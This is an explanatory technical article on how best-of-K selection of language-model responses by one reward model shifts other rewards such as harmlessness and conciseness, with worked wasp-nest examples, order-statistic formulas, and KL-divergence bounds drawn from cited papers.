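# How choosing the best of K responses by one reward can lower other rewards

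## Choosing one response from K by its reward

Best-of-K selection, which many papers call best-of-N, is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes K responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the one that scored highest. The score usually measures a single quality, such as helpfulness, but the people who run the system also want answers to be harmless and reasonably short. A larger K tends to raise the quality that the score measures, but it can also lower these other qualities.

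Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the loft, and the model writes four responses. The scores below are invented. Each column has its own scale, and higher is better in all three.

| Response | Words | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: call a pest controller and keep the hatch shut | 30 | 1.0 | 0.09 | −0.35 |
| B: which spray to buy, how to use it, when to call a professional | 120 | 3.0 | 0.06 | −0.50 |
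| C: wait until the colony dies off in winter, then take the nest down | 90 | 2.0 | 0.07 | −0.45 |
| D: a full guide to removing it tonight, with ladder and spray, and not a word about stings or allergies | 410 | 6.0 | 0.02 | −0.75 |

If the system picks by helpfulness, the user gets D, the longest and least cautious answer. The model's weights haven't changed, and it is exactly as likely to write A as before. But someone who reads only the responses the system returns, over many prompts like this one, would conclude that the assistant had become long-winded and careless.

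### The procedure

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set the method out in three steps:

1. Draw K responses to the prompt, independently, from the reference model.
2. Compute a reward for each of them.
3. Return the response with the highest reward.

The reference model is the language model that writes the candidates, and selection does not change it. It writes each candidate independently, without the earlier ones in its context, so the candidates differ only through the randomness of sampling. When K = 1, the system is the same as the reference model.

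Best-of-K can only return responses that the reference model could have written, but it can make a rare kind of response the usual one. For example, consider the 10% of the reference model's responses to a prompt that score highest. A single draw falls in this group 10% of the time. The best of K draws falls in it whenever at least one draw does, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^K$. This probability is 34% for K = 4, 81% for K = 16 and 99.9% for K = 64.

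How much more common a given response becomes depends only on K and on the response's rank. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use this fact to evaluate the method without knowing the probability of any response. In the simple case, where the reference model has very many possible responses and ties are negligible, a response that outscores a share F of the others becomes

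$$K \cdot F^{K-1}$$

times as probable as it was. For K = 4, a response at the very top becomes four times as probable and a middling one (F = 0.5) half as probable. For K = 16 the top response gains a factor of 16, and the middling one drops to about one two-thousandth of its former probability.

The choice depends only on the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten or replacing each score with its percentile doesn't change which response is chosen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats the scores as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which loses little generality.

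Researchers usually summarise the size of the whole shift by the KL divergence, a general statistical measure for comparing two probability distributions. Here it is the average, over the responses the system returns, of the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made each one. It is zero when K = 1 and grows with K. Developers also use it when they train language models on human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward so that the model does not drift too far from its starting point. Best-of-K has no such penalty, and the choice of K limits the shift instead. Lambert points out in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of an online book on these training methods, that one can still measure the KL divergence of a best-of-K system and so compare it with a trained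 model. The KL divergence measures the size of the shift but not its direction, so a system that picks the most helpful of 16 responses and one that picks the shortest of 16 have the same KL divergence (ties aside) but may return quite different answers.

### Where the scores come from

People can usually say which of two answers they find more helpful, even though nobody has a formula for helpfulness. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. In the standard method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, annotators choose between two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the model to score the chosen responses higher than the rejected ones. The model is often a pretrained language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

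The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If two responses have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, an annotator is predicted to prefer either one with 50% probability. If one response's reward is a point higher, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers it is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

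The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding five to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. The constant can even differ between prompts, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. A raw reward of 3 therefore doesn't show whether a response is good, but it can be compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

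In one example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback that Liu and colleagues use throughout their survey, an annotator compared models' answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check. The annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer, which was more up to date, longer and more hedged, but the label doesn't record why.

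Whether a reward model measures helpfulness or harmlessness depends mostly on whether annotators picked the more helpful or the less harmful answer in its training data. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, scored the two qualities with separate reward models, both built on GPT-2. Their prompts ranged from requests for a workout plan to requests that are hard to answer both helpfully and harmlessly, such as those for insults and private information.

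Son and colleagues measured conciseness by multiplying an existing verbosity score by −1. The score came from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates a response on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM. Its developers fitted the objective scores by linear regression on features from a language model, rather than by the Bradley–Terry method. Step 2 of the procedure can use any numerical score, whatever its source. In another experiment, Son and colleagues used the probability that a response supports a given value, such as justice or autonomy. A general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers can also provide the score.

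The selection reward is the reward used to choose the winning candidate. The other rewards are those that someone measures or cares about but that play no part in the choice. In the wasp example, helpfulness is the selection reward, and harmlessness and conciseness are other rewards. The same reward can have either role, so in a system that picked the shortest candidate, conciseness would be the selection reward and helpfulness would be one of the other rewards. One of the other rewards may also be a better measure of the quality that the selection reward is meant to capture. For example, the selection reward may be a model's estimate of helpfulness, while human judgement of helpfulness is one of the other rewards. If the estimate keeps rising with K while the real quality stalls or falls, researchers call this overoptimisation. Other rewards can change with K even if no one computes them.

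### Putting rewards on a common scale

When a single reward model picks the best response, the scale of its scores doesn't affect which response is chosen. The scale matters when someone wants to claim that selection gained more helpfulness than it lost in harmlessness, or to combine the two rewards.

Reward scales differ a lot in practice. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying the internals of reward models, compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a model that outputs a single score, on pairs of responses from a standard test set. On pairs about helpfulness, the scores of the two responses differed by 6.4 points on average under Skywork-Reward and by 0.08 under ArmoRM. This doesn't show that ArmoRM ranks pairs less well, because its scores are on a different scale and a model can rank pairs well with small gaps. Putting these gaps into the Bradley–Terry formula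 would misleadingly give near certainty about which response people prefer for the larger gap, and little better than a coin toss for the smaller one.

The usual remedy is to standardise the reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over a large sample of the reference model's responses.

$$z = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

A standardised reward of 1 means that a response scored one standard deviation above the language model's average response, whichever reward model scored it. Son and colleagues standardised their rewards this way, using the mean and standard deviation from their training data, so that differences in scale would not affect their results.

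In the wasp example, suppose the reference model's answers have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0 on helpfulness, a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.02 on harmlessness, and a mean of −0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 on conciseness.

| Response | Helpfulness (z) | Harmlessness (z) | Conciseness (z) | Sum of raw scores | Sum of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0.74 | +2.5 |
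| B | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.56 | +0.5 |
| C | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.62 | +1.0 |
| D | +2.0 | −2.0 | −2.5 | 5.27 | −2.5 |

Someone who added up the raw scores would pick by helpfulness alone, because its scores are so much larger, while believing they had weighed all three qualities. Standardising the scores first reverses the order of the four answers.

Standardising the rewards does not determine how much each quality matters. One standard deviation of harmlessness may be the difference between a safe answer and an injury, while one standard deviation of conciseness may be only a few extra sentences. *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (Yoon, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) starts from the difficulty that helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness can each have a reward model, but it is hard to know how a particular user would weigh them. The choice of sample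 used for standardising also matters. A mean taken over many prompts mixes differences between responses with differences between prompts. For example, a prompt that asks for insults will lower the harmlessness of nearly every response to it.

### Where the method is in use

The most direct use of best-of-K is at response time. It needs only samples from the reference model, so a company can apply it to a model that it can access through an API but cannot modify. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that wants a third-party assistant to suit its customers. Each answer requires K generations. According to Lambert, techniques related to best-of-K are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query.

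Developers also use the procedure to pick training data, in a method called rejection sampling. They generate several responses to each of many prompts, score them all, keep the best and fine-tune the model on those. This does change the model's weights, and the model learns from data that reflects whatever the selection did to the other rewards. Lambert lists WebGPT, Anthropic's early helpful and harmless assistant and Llama 2 Chat among the projects that used rejection sampling. In 2025, Huang and colleagues described best-of-K and similar methods as widely used throughout the post-training of frontier models.

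With several prompts, rejection sampling can keep the top response to each prompt or the top responses overall. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best five responses overall takes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. Leaving out the fifth prompt is sensible if 0.6 is a poor score. But a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons has no fixed zero across prompts, so all scores for that prompt may simply run low. Keeping the best response to each prompt avoids this problem.

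Best-of-K can also be used to test reward models. The common benchmark, RewardBench, checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning. Best-of-K is a harder test because a single response with an undeserved high score can be chosen over all the others. Lambert suggests taking responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fine-tuning one copy of a model on responses picked by the reward model and another on responses picked at random. If the first copy does no better than the second, either the reward model or the pool of responses is giving no useful signal. Schweisthal and colleagues tested reward models without fine-tuning. They stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems and computed how often the highest-scoring response was correct at different values of K. Both tests measure accuracy,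 so a reward model could pass them even if the responses it picked got longer with every increase in K.

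## How selecting on one reward changes the average of another

If the more helpful answers to the wasp question tend to be less harmless, then the most helpful of K answers will tend to be less harmless than one picked at random.

There is a short formula for the size of this effect when the two rewards are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does every weighted sum of the two. It has three ingredients. The within-prompt correlation ρ is the correlation between the two rewards across different responses to the same prompt. The standard deviation σ₂ measures how much the other reward varies among those responses. And m(K) is the average size of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Going from a single response to the best of K changes the other reward, on average, by

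$$\rho \times \sigma_2 \times m(K)$$

Suppose ρ is −0.4 for the wasp prompt, and the means and standard deviations given earlier describe the answers to that prompt. For K = 16, m(K) is 1.77. Average harmlessness then falls by 0.4 × 0.02 × 1.77 = 0.014, from 0.06 to about 0.046. Average helpfulness rises by 2.0 × 1.77 = 3.5, from 2.0 to 5.5. Helpfulness therefore rises by 1.77 standard deviations, while harmlessness falls by 0.71 standard deviations.

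### Proof by regression

Call the selection reward $R_1$ and the other reward $R_2$, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The proof splits $R_2$ into a part that a straight line predicts from $R_1$ and a remainder:

$$R_2 = \mu_2 + \rho\,\sigma_2\,\frac{R_1 - \mu_1}{\sigma_1} + \varepsilon$$

This is the ordinary regression line, and ε is its residual. With this slope, ε has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $R_1$, whatever the distributions of the rewards. If the rewards are jointly normal, ε is also independent of $R_1$, so a response's selection score gives no information about its ε.

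Here is the split for the four wasp answers, in standardised units and with ρ = −0.4.

| Response | Helpfulness (z) | Harmlessness predicted by the line | Actual harmlessness (z) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | +0.2 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| D | +2.0 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

Answer D is less cautious than its helpfulness alone would suggest, and that part of its caution score is due to chance. The other part, −0.8, is the systematic reduction in caution that comes from picking a very helpful answer.

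The rest of the argument takes three steps.

1. The system chooses the winner by $R_1$ alone. Since ε is independent of $R_1$, the winner's ε is like that of any other candidate, and its average is zero.
2. The winner's standardised selection score, $(R_1 - \mu_1)/\sigma_1$, is the largest of K independent standard normal draws. Its average is m(K) by definition.
3. Putting both averages into the regression equation gives $\mu_2 + \rho\,\sigma_2\,m(K)$ for the winner, against $\mu_2$ for a single response.

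The formula describes an average, and single answers scatter widely around it. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, gives the variance alongside the mean:

$$\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2) + \sigma_2^2\rho^2 \times \text{(variance of the largest of K draws)}$$

For ρ = −0.4 and K = 16, this gives a standard deviation of 0.94σ₂, only slightly less than the σ₂ of unselected responses. So although selection lowers the average by 0.71σ₂, about 23% of the returned answers are still more harmless than the reference model's average answer, compared with 50% before selection. Someone who reads a handful of answers could easily miss this shift.

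The result is older than language models. Statisticians who rank a sample by one variable call the second variable's value for the item at a given rank the concomitant of that order statistic. According to Scaria's *Concomitants of Order Statistics from Morgenstern Family* (2003), David introduced the idea in 1973 with the same regression model as above, and Bhattacharya arrived at it almost simultaneously under the name "induced order statistics". David and Nagaraja's *Order Statistics* (2003) covers the subject at textbook length. Pham used it in recommender systems to speed up the search for the items that best match a user.

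Animal breeders use the same formula. If they breed only from the heaviest rams and the quality of the flock's wool also changes, they call the change in wool a correlated response to selection. Their version has extra factors for heritability because offspring inherit only part of their parents' advantage. Best-of-K doesn't need these factors because it returns the selected response itself.

### How fast the loss grows with K

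The expected maximum m(K) has no simple closed form for general K, but a computer can evaluate it from an integral that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for every rank. For the top rank it is

$$m(K) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot K\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the share of draws below x. The factor $K\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}$ is the reweighting from the previous section, $K \cdot F^{K-1}$, with F written as Φ(x). In other words, m(K) is the mean of a bell curve after selection has reweighted it.

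| K | m(K) | √(2 ln K) | Change in the other reward at ρ = −0.4, in units of σ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | −0.41 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 | −0.57 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | −0.71 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 | −0.83 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 | −0.94 |

For other values of K, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) offers a simple formula, $(0.2069 \ln\ln K + 0.942)^4$, fitted for K from 2 to 100 million. At K = 64 it gives 2.34, which agrees with the table.

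Most of the loss occurs at small K. Going from 1 candidate to 4 lowers the average of the other reward by 0.41 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 lowers it by 0.23. Reaching twice the loss at K = 16 would take roughly 2,800 candidates.

The chance that a single draw from a bell curve exceeds a high value t shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$. The best of K draws typically lies near the value that one draw in K exceeds, so we set $e^{-t^2/2} = 1/K$. Taking logarithms gives $t^2/2 = \ln K$, and therefore $t = \sqrt{2 \ln K}$.

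One can also prove that √(2 ln K) is an upper limit. Write M for the largest of the K draws. For any positive t, $e^{t\,m(K)}$ is at most the average of $e^{tM}$ (by Jensen's inequality), and that average is at most the sum of the averages of $e^{tZ}$ over all K draws Z, which is $K e^{t^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

$$m(K) \le \frac{\ln K}{t} + \frac{t}{2}$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on avoiding over-selection in best-of-K, also quotes the matching lower limit: the gap between m(K) and √(2 ln K) shrinks to zero. It does so very slowly. The gap is still 0.54 at K = 64 and 0.48 at K = 1,000, so √(2 ln K) describes the shape of the growth well but overstates the loss at the values of K that people actually use. The table's second column is the one to calculate with.

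Some recent evidence suggests that selection among normal draws isn't far from what happens with real reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward, trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimised against the small models by best-of-K and by another method. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws. It predicts that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence until the small model's limited training data prevents further gains. The KL divergence of best-of-K grows like ln K, so the predicted growth with K has the same shape as in the table. Their fitted curves explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measured gains (R²). The experiment paired two measures of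 the same quality, though, so it is weaker support for applying the formula to a pair such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

### What the correlation determines

In the normal model, the average of the selection reward rises by m(K) standard deviations, and the average of the other reward changes by ρ × m(K) of its own standard deviations. The second change is therefore ρ times the first at every K. If ρ = −0.4 and the system selects on helpfulness, each standard deviation gained in average helpfulness comes with a drop of 0.4 standard deviations in average harmlessness, whether the system draws 4 or 4,000 candidates.

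If a developer values one standard deviation of harmlessness at w times one standard deviation of helpfulness, the net benefit of selection is (1 − 0.4w) × m(K). When w is below 2.5, a larger K is always better, ignoring the computation needed to generate more candidates. When w is above 2.5, K = 1 is best. A moderate K can be best only if the relation between the rewards isn't a straight line, or if the developer minds a second unit of lost harmlessness more than the first.

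A negative ρ also gives the average loss as a fraction of the worst possible one. Cook notes that the expected gap between the largest and smallest of K draws is twice the expected maximum, so, because the bell curve is symmetric, the smallest is on average −m(K). With 16 candidates, always returning the least harmless one would lower harmlessness by an average of 1.77 standard deviations. Picking the most helpful one when ρ = −0.4 lowers it by 0.71, or 40% as much.

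A positive correlation turns these losses into gains of the same size. If ρ is +0.4, picking the most helpful of 16 answers raises average harmlessness by 0.71 standard deviations, even if nobody measures harmlessness. *From Curiosity to Caution* analyses a case where the other reward is the true quality and the selection reward is a reward model's imperfect estimate of it. In its simplified setting, which the paper doesn't present as a realistic model of language, the estimate equals the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed. If the error varies as much as the true quality does, ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so selection achieves 71% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would, whatever the value of K. This kind of error therefore makes the improvement smaller but never makes average true quality fall as K grows. Overoptimisation of that kind requires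 something this model leaves out.

If ρ is zero and the rewards are jointly normal, they are independent, so selection leaves the other reward's entire distribution unchanged. This conclusion depends on joint normality, as a later example will show.

### Only the correlation within a prompt counts

All K candidates answer the same prompt, so selection changes only the response, for example from one answer about wasps to another. It can't replace a dangerous question with a safe one. Both ρ and σ₂ in the formula must therefore be computed from responses to the same prompt.

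The correlation is easy to get wrong because the obvious way to estimate it is to pool all the scored responses. For example, one prompt might ask for a workout plan and another for insults to send to a neighbour. The table below gives invented scores from 0 to 10, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second in each cell.

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Average |
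|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workout plan | 6, 9 | 7, 8 | 8, 9 | 9, 6 | 7.5, 8 |
| Insults | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 1 | 2.5, 3 |

Within each prompt, the correlation between the two rewards is −0.73. Across all eight responses it is +0.69, because the workout plan responses score well on both rewards and the insult responses score badly on both.

If these are the four candidates for each prompt, best-of-4 returns the workout answer with harmlessness 6 and the insults with harmlessness 1, so average harmlessness falls by 2 points, from 5.5 to 3.5. With the pooled figures, the formula would wrongly predict a rise of 0.69 × 2.78 × 1.03, or about 2 points. The two changes are about the same size only by coincidence.

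Pooled correlations do matter when rejection sampling keeps the top responses overall, because responses to different prompts are then compared with each other. In this example, the two most helpful of the eight responses are both workout plans, and their average harmlessness is 7.5. The increase from 5.5 comes entirely from discarding the request for insults, which a model can't do if it has to answer whatever its users ask.

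The correlation may also differ between prompts. The average change over many prompts is then m(K) times the average of ρ × σ₂, with ρ and σ₂ computed separately for each prompt. If ρ is −0.6 on half the prompts and +0.2 on the other half, with σ₂ equal to 1 throughout, harmlessness falls by 0.35 on average at K = 16. This average combines a loss of 1.06 on the first half with a gain of 0.35 on the second. If the first half consists of the medical questions, the overall average shows only about a third of the loss on them.

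### When the relation is not a straight line

The regression line above was straight because the rewards were jointly normal. Real rewards may not be, and the relation between them can be curved. For example, more detail might make an answer safer at first, when it includes warnings and conditions, and then less safe once it gives complete instructions.

The proof needs little change to cover this. Let g(z) be the average of the other reward, measured from its overall mean, among responses whose standardised selection score is z. Then the expected change in the other reward is the average of g over the winner's score:

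$$\text{expected change} = E[\,g(M)\,]$$

where M is the winning score. Scaria credits this general result to a 1977 paper by the statistician S. S. Yang. It holds because the choice depends only on the selection scores: once the winner's score is known, the scores of the losing candidates add no information about its other reward. If g is the straight line ρσ₂z and the scores are normal, the expression reduces to the earlier formula. Anyone with a sample of scored responses can estimate g, and there are also limits on the change that hold for any distribution.

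Suppose the selection scores are standard normal and

$$g(z) = 0.6z - 0.2(z^2 - 1)$$

The first term is a positive correlation like those above. The second term bends the curve downwards, and the −1 inside it keeps the overall average at zero. The curve rises until z = 1.5 and then falls. Responses more than 3.3 standard deviations above the mean on the selection reward score below average on the other.

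Computing the expected change requires the average of M, which is m(K), and the average of M², which is m(K)² plus the variance of M.

| K | From the straight part | From the bend | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.62 | −0.11 | +0.51 |
| 8 | +0.85 | −0.28 | +0.57 |
| 16 | +1.06 | −0.48 | +0.58 |
| 64 | +1.41 | −0.94 | +0.47 |

The other reward's average rises until there are about a dozen candidates, then declines. At K = 64 it is still higher than without selection, but lower than at K = 4. By K = 1,000 almost all of the gain is gone, and at larger K the average falls below where it started. This happens because the gain from the linear part grows with m(K), roughly as the square root of ln K, while the loss from the curved part grows roughly as ln K and eventually exceeds the gain.

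None of this shows up in the correlation, because the bell curve is symmetric and the bend therefore adds nothing to the covariance. If σ₂ is 1, the correlation is exactly +0.6, and a developer who relied on it would expect a gain of 1.41 at K = 64, three times the real one. If we remove the straight part, leaving g(z) = −0.2(z² − 1), the correlation is zero and best-of-2 does not change the other reward's average. But best-of-64 lowers that average by 0.94, as much as a correlation of −0.4 would in the normal model.

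*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies turning points like this one in general, and one of its formulas helps explain them. If K increased by a tiny amount, the percentage change in each response's probability would be proportional to 1/K + ln u, where u is the response's percentile on the selection reward, written as a fraction. This is positive only when u is above $e^{-1/K}$. Increasing K therefore shifts probability towards the top 22% of responses at K = 4, the top 6% at K = 16, and the top 1.6% at K = 64. The other reward keeps improving only as long as these shrinking top groups score better on it than the responses they displace. The paper calls a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and the reverse "reward grokking". Reversing both signs in the example gives the second pattern, with a loss of 0.51 at K = 4 that shrinks to 0.47 at K = 64. So a loss at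 small K doesn't prove that a larger K will cause a larger loss, either.

An early experiment found this rise and fall with actual reward models. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) selected responses with small reward models trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons, then scored the selected responses with a larger model trained on 9,600. The small models' rank correlations with the large one averaged between 0.19 and 0.36, but varied widely. As the number of candidates grew, the large model's scores for the selected responses rose up to a point and then fell. If the two rewards had been jointly normal with a positive correlation, the average score would have kept rising.

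A gain at small K therefore does not guarantee a gain at large K, and testing more prompts at the same small K does little to help. In the example, the harm comes from responses that score more than 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-4 returns such a response on about 0.2% of prompts, best-of-64 on about 3%, and best-of-1,000 on about 38%. A developer who tested 500 prompts at K = 4 would expect to see about one such response.

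## Limits on how much another reward can fall

A developer may not know the correlation that the formula ρσ₂m(K) requires, and the rewards may not be jointly normal, as it assumes. Even then, how far any other reward can fall is limited, because best-of-K can only choose among K responses from the reference model.

### Rare bad answers

Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers to the wasp question recommend pouring petrol into the nest. The system can return such an answer only if at least one of the K candidates recommends petrol, which happens with probability $1-0.99^K$. In general, if a share p of the reference model's responses to a prompt have some property, the returned response has it with probability at most

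$$1-(1-p)^K$$

| K | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 14.9% | 81.5% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 47.4% | 99.9% |

The probability reaches this limit when every petrol answer scores higher on the selection reward than every other answer. The system then returns a petrol answer whenever the K responses include one.

Far fewer users get petrol advice if the link between helpfulness scores and petrol advice is weaker. Suppose the petrol answers all fall in the top 10% for helpfulness, but are evenly mixed with the safer answers there. At K = 16, the chosen answer comes from that top 10% with probability 81.5%, and one in ten of the answers there recommends petrol, so 8.1% of users get petrol advice. This figure never exceeds 10%, however large K becomes. If helpfulness scores are unrelated to whether an answer recommends petrol, it stays at 1%.

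The correlation in the previous section had to come from responses to a single prompt, but this limit can safely be computed from a base rate p averaged over prompts. Because the limit is a concave function of p, the result is at least as high as the average of the limits for the separate prompts. However, a small p is hard to measure. Someone who reads 300 responses from the reference model and finds no petrol advice can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%, which still allows petrol advice in up to 47% of answers at K = 64.

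Best-of-K can raise a property's frequency by the most percentage points when the property is neither very rare nor very common. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a formula for this maximum as one of several measures of how far best-of-K moves the distribution. At K = 16, the largest possible rise is 78 points, from 17% of responses to 95%.

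### The KL divergence of best-of-K

For a reward on a continuous scale, such as conciseness, a limit on the average is more useful, and the KL divergence provides one. Write π(y) for the probability that the reference model writes response y to a given prompt, and π_K(y) for the probability that best-of-K returns it. The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi_K(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_K(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

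If every single response is very improbable, the ratio inside the logarithm is the familiar $K \cdot F^{K-1}$, and its logarithm is ln K + (K − 1) ln F. The winner's F is the largest of K uniform draws, and the average of its logarithm is −1/K. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

This is 1.84 at K = 16 and 3.17 at K = 64.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-K, though many papers have used it as the exact value. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-K returns the worse response only if all K draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^K$. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, which is the value for a system that always returns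 the better response. The formula exceeds this limit from K = 5 onward and grows without bound.

The formula is wrong here because it assumes that more draws can always produce a slightly better response. Once the model has written its best possible response, further draws can at most match it.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2K(K − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at K = 64 is less than 0.01. The error becomes large when K times the probability of the top-scoring response is well above 1. They tested a few prompts on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For "What is the capital of France?", which leaves little room for variety, the formula was clearly too high even at K of about 20. They saw similar trends when the selection reward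 was brevity.

Mroueh proved the same inequality under weaker assumptions and showed that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible responses, no two have the same reward, and the rewards are smoothly distributed. The formula should be close for long, open-ended answers. For short factual ones, it overestimates the KL divergence, so the true limit on how much other rewards can fall is tighter than the one calculated from the formula.

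### From the KL divergence to a limit on the average

The limit requires that extreme values of the other reward are rare enough. A reward R with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every positive or negative t,

$$\ln E\left[e^{t(R-\mu)}\right] \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

where the average is over the reference model's responses. A normal reward satisfies this with equality when σ is its standard deviation. Roughly speaking, other sub-Gaussian rewards have tails no heavier than those of some bell curve.

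Let $\mu_2$ be the mean of the other reward $R_2$ before selection, and let $L$ be the amount by which selection lowers that mean. The proof has three steps.

1. For any positive t, the quantity tL − KL is the average, over the returned responses, of the logarithm of $e^{t(\mu_2-R_2)} \cdot \pi(y)/\pi_K(y)$.
2. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The factor $\pi(y)/\pi_K(y)$ turns an average over returned responses into one over the reference model's responses. So tL − KL is at most $\ln E[e^{t(\mu_2-R_2)}]$, which is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$ by the sub-Gaussian condition.
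3. Rearranging gives $L \le \mathrm{KL}/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, where it gives

$$L \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Mroueh states the result as a limit on how much a reward can rise, and reversing the reward's sign turns it into a limit on how much the reward can fall. The limit doesn't depend on the correlation between the two rewards.

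The table compares this limit with the loss in the normal model at ρ = −1, where the most helpful candidate is always the least harmless. The last column gives a limit that holds for any reward with a finite standard deviation. Losses are in units of σ, which is the standard deviation in the last two columns.

| K | KL (formula) | Limit for a sub-Gaussian reward | Normal case, ρ = −1 | Limit for any reward |
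|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 1.42 | 1.81 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 2.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 5.59 |

At K = 16, the other reward can fall by at most 1.92 standard deviations, compared with a fall of 1.77 for normally distributed rewards with ρ = −1. The limit is slightly higher because it covers every way of shifting the distribution as much as choosing the best of 16 does, including training the model.

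These limits are high even for small K. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19, but it can lower another reward by more than half a standard deviation. Beirami and colleagues describe a small KL divergence as a sign that a model has largely kept its original capabilities, but this inequality guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 standard deviations only if the KL divergence is 0.005 or less. No K above 1 meets that condition when the formula is accurate.

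In the two-response model, by contrast, the other reward can never fall by more than one standard deviation. Suppose the two responses score −1 and +1 on the other reward, and the one that scores higher on the selection reward is the one that scores −1. The standard deviation is 1, and the average falls from 0 towards −1 as K grows. The formula for the KL divergence would allow a fall of 1.92 standard deviations at K = 16. The loss therefore levels off early on prompts with only a few possible answers.

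### Rewards with heavy tails

Reward models don't guarantee thin tails. Mroueh points out that most are unbounded, because their last layer can output any number.

The table's last column does not need thin tails. Call the reweighting factor $w = K F^{K-1}$. The change in the other reward's average is the covariance between w and that reward across the reference model's responses, and a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of w is

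$$\frac{K-1}{\sqrt{2K-1}}$$

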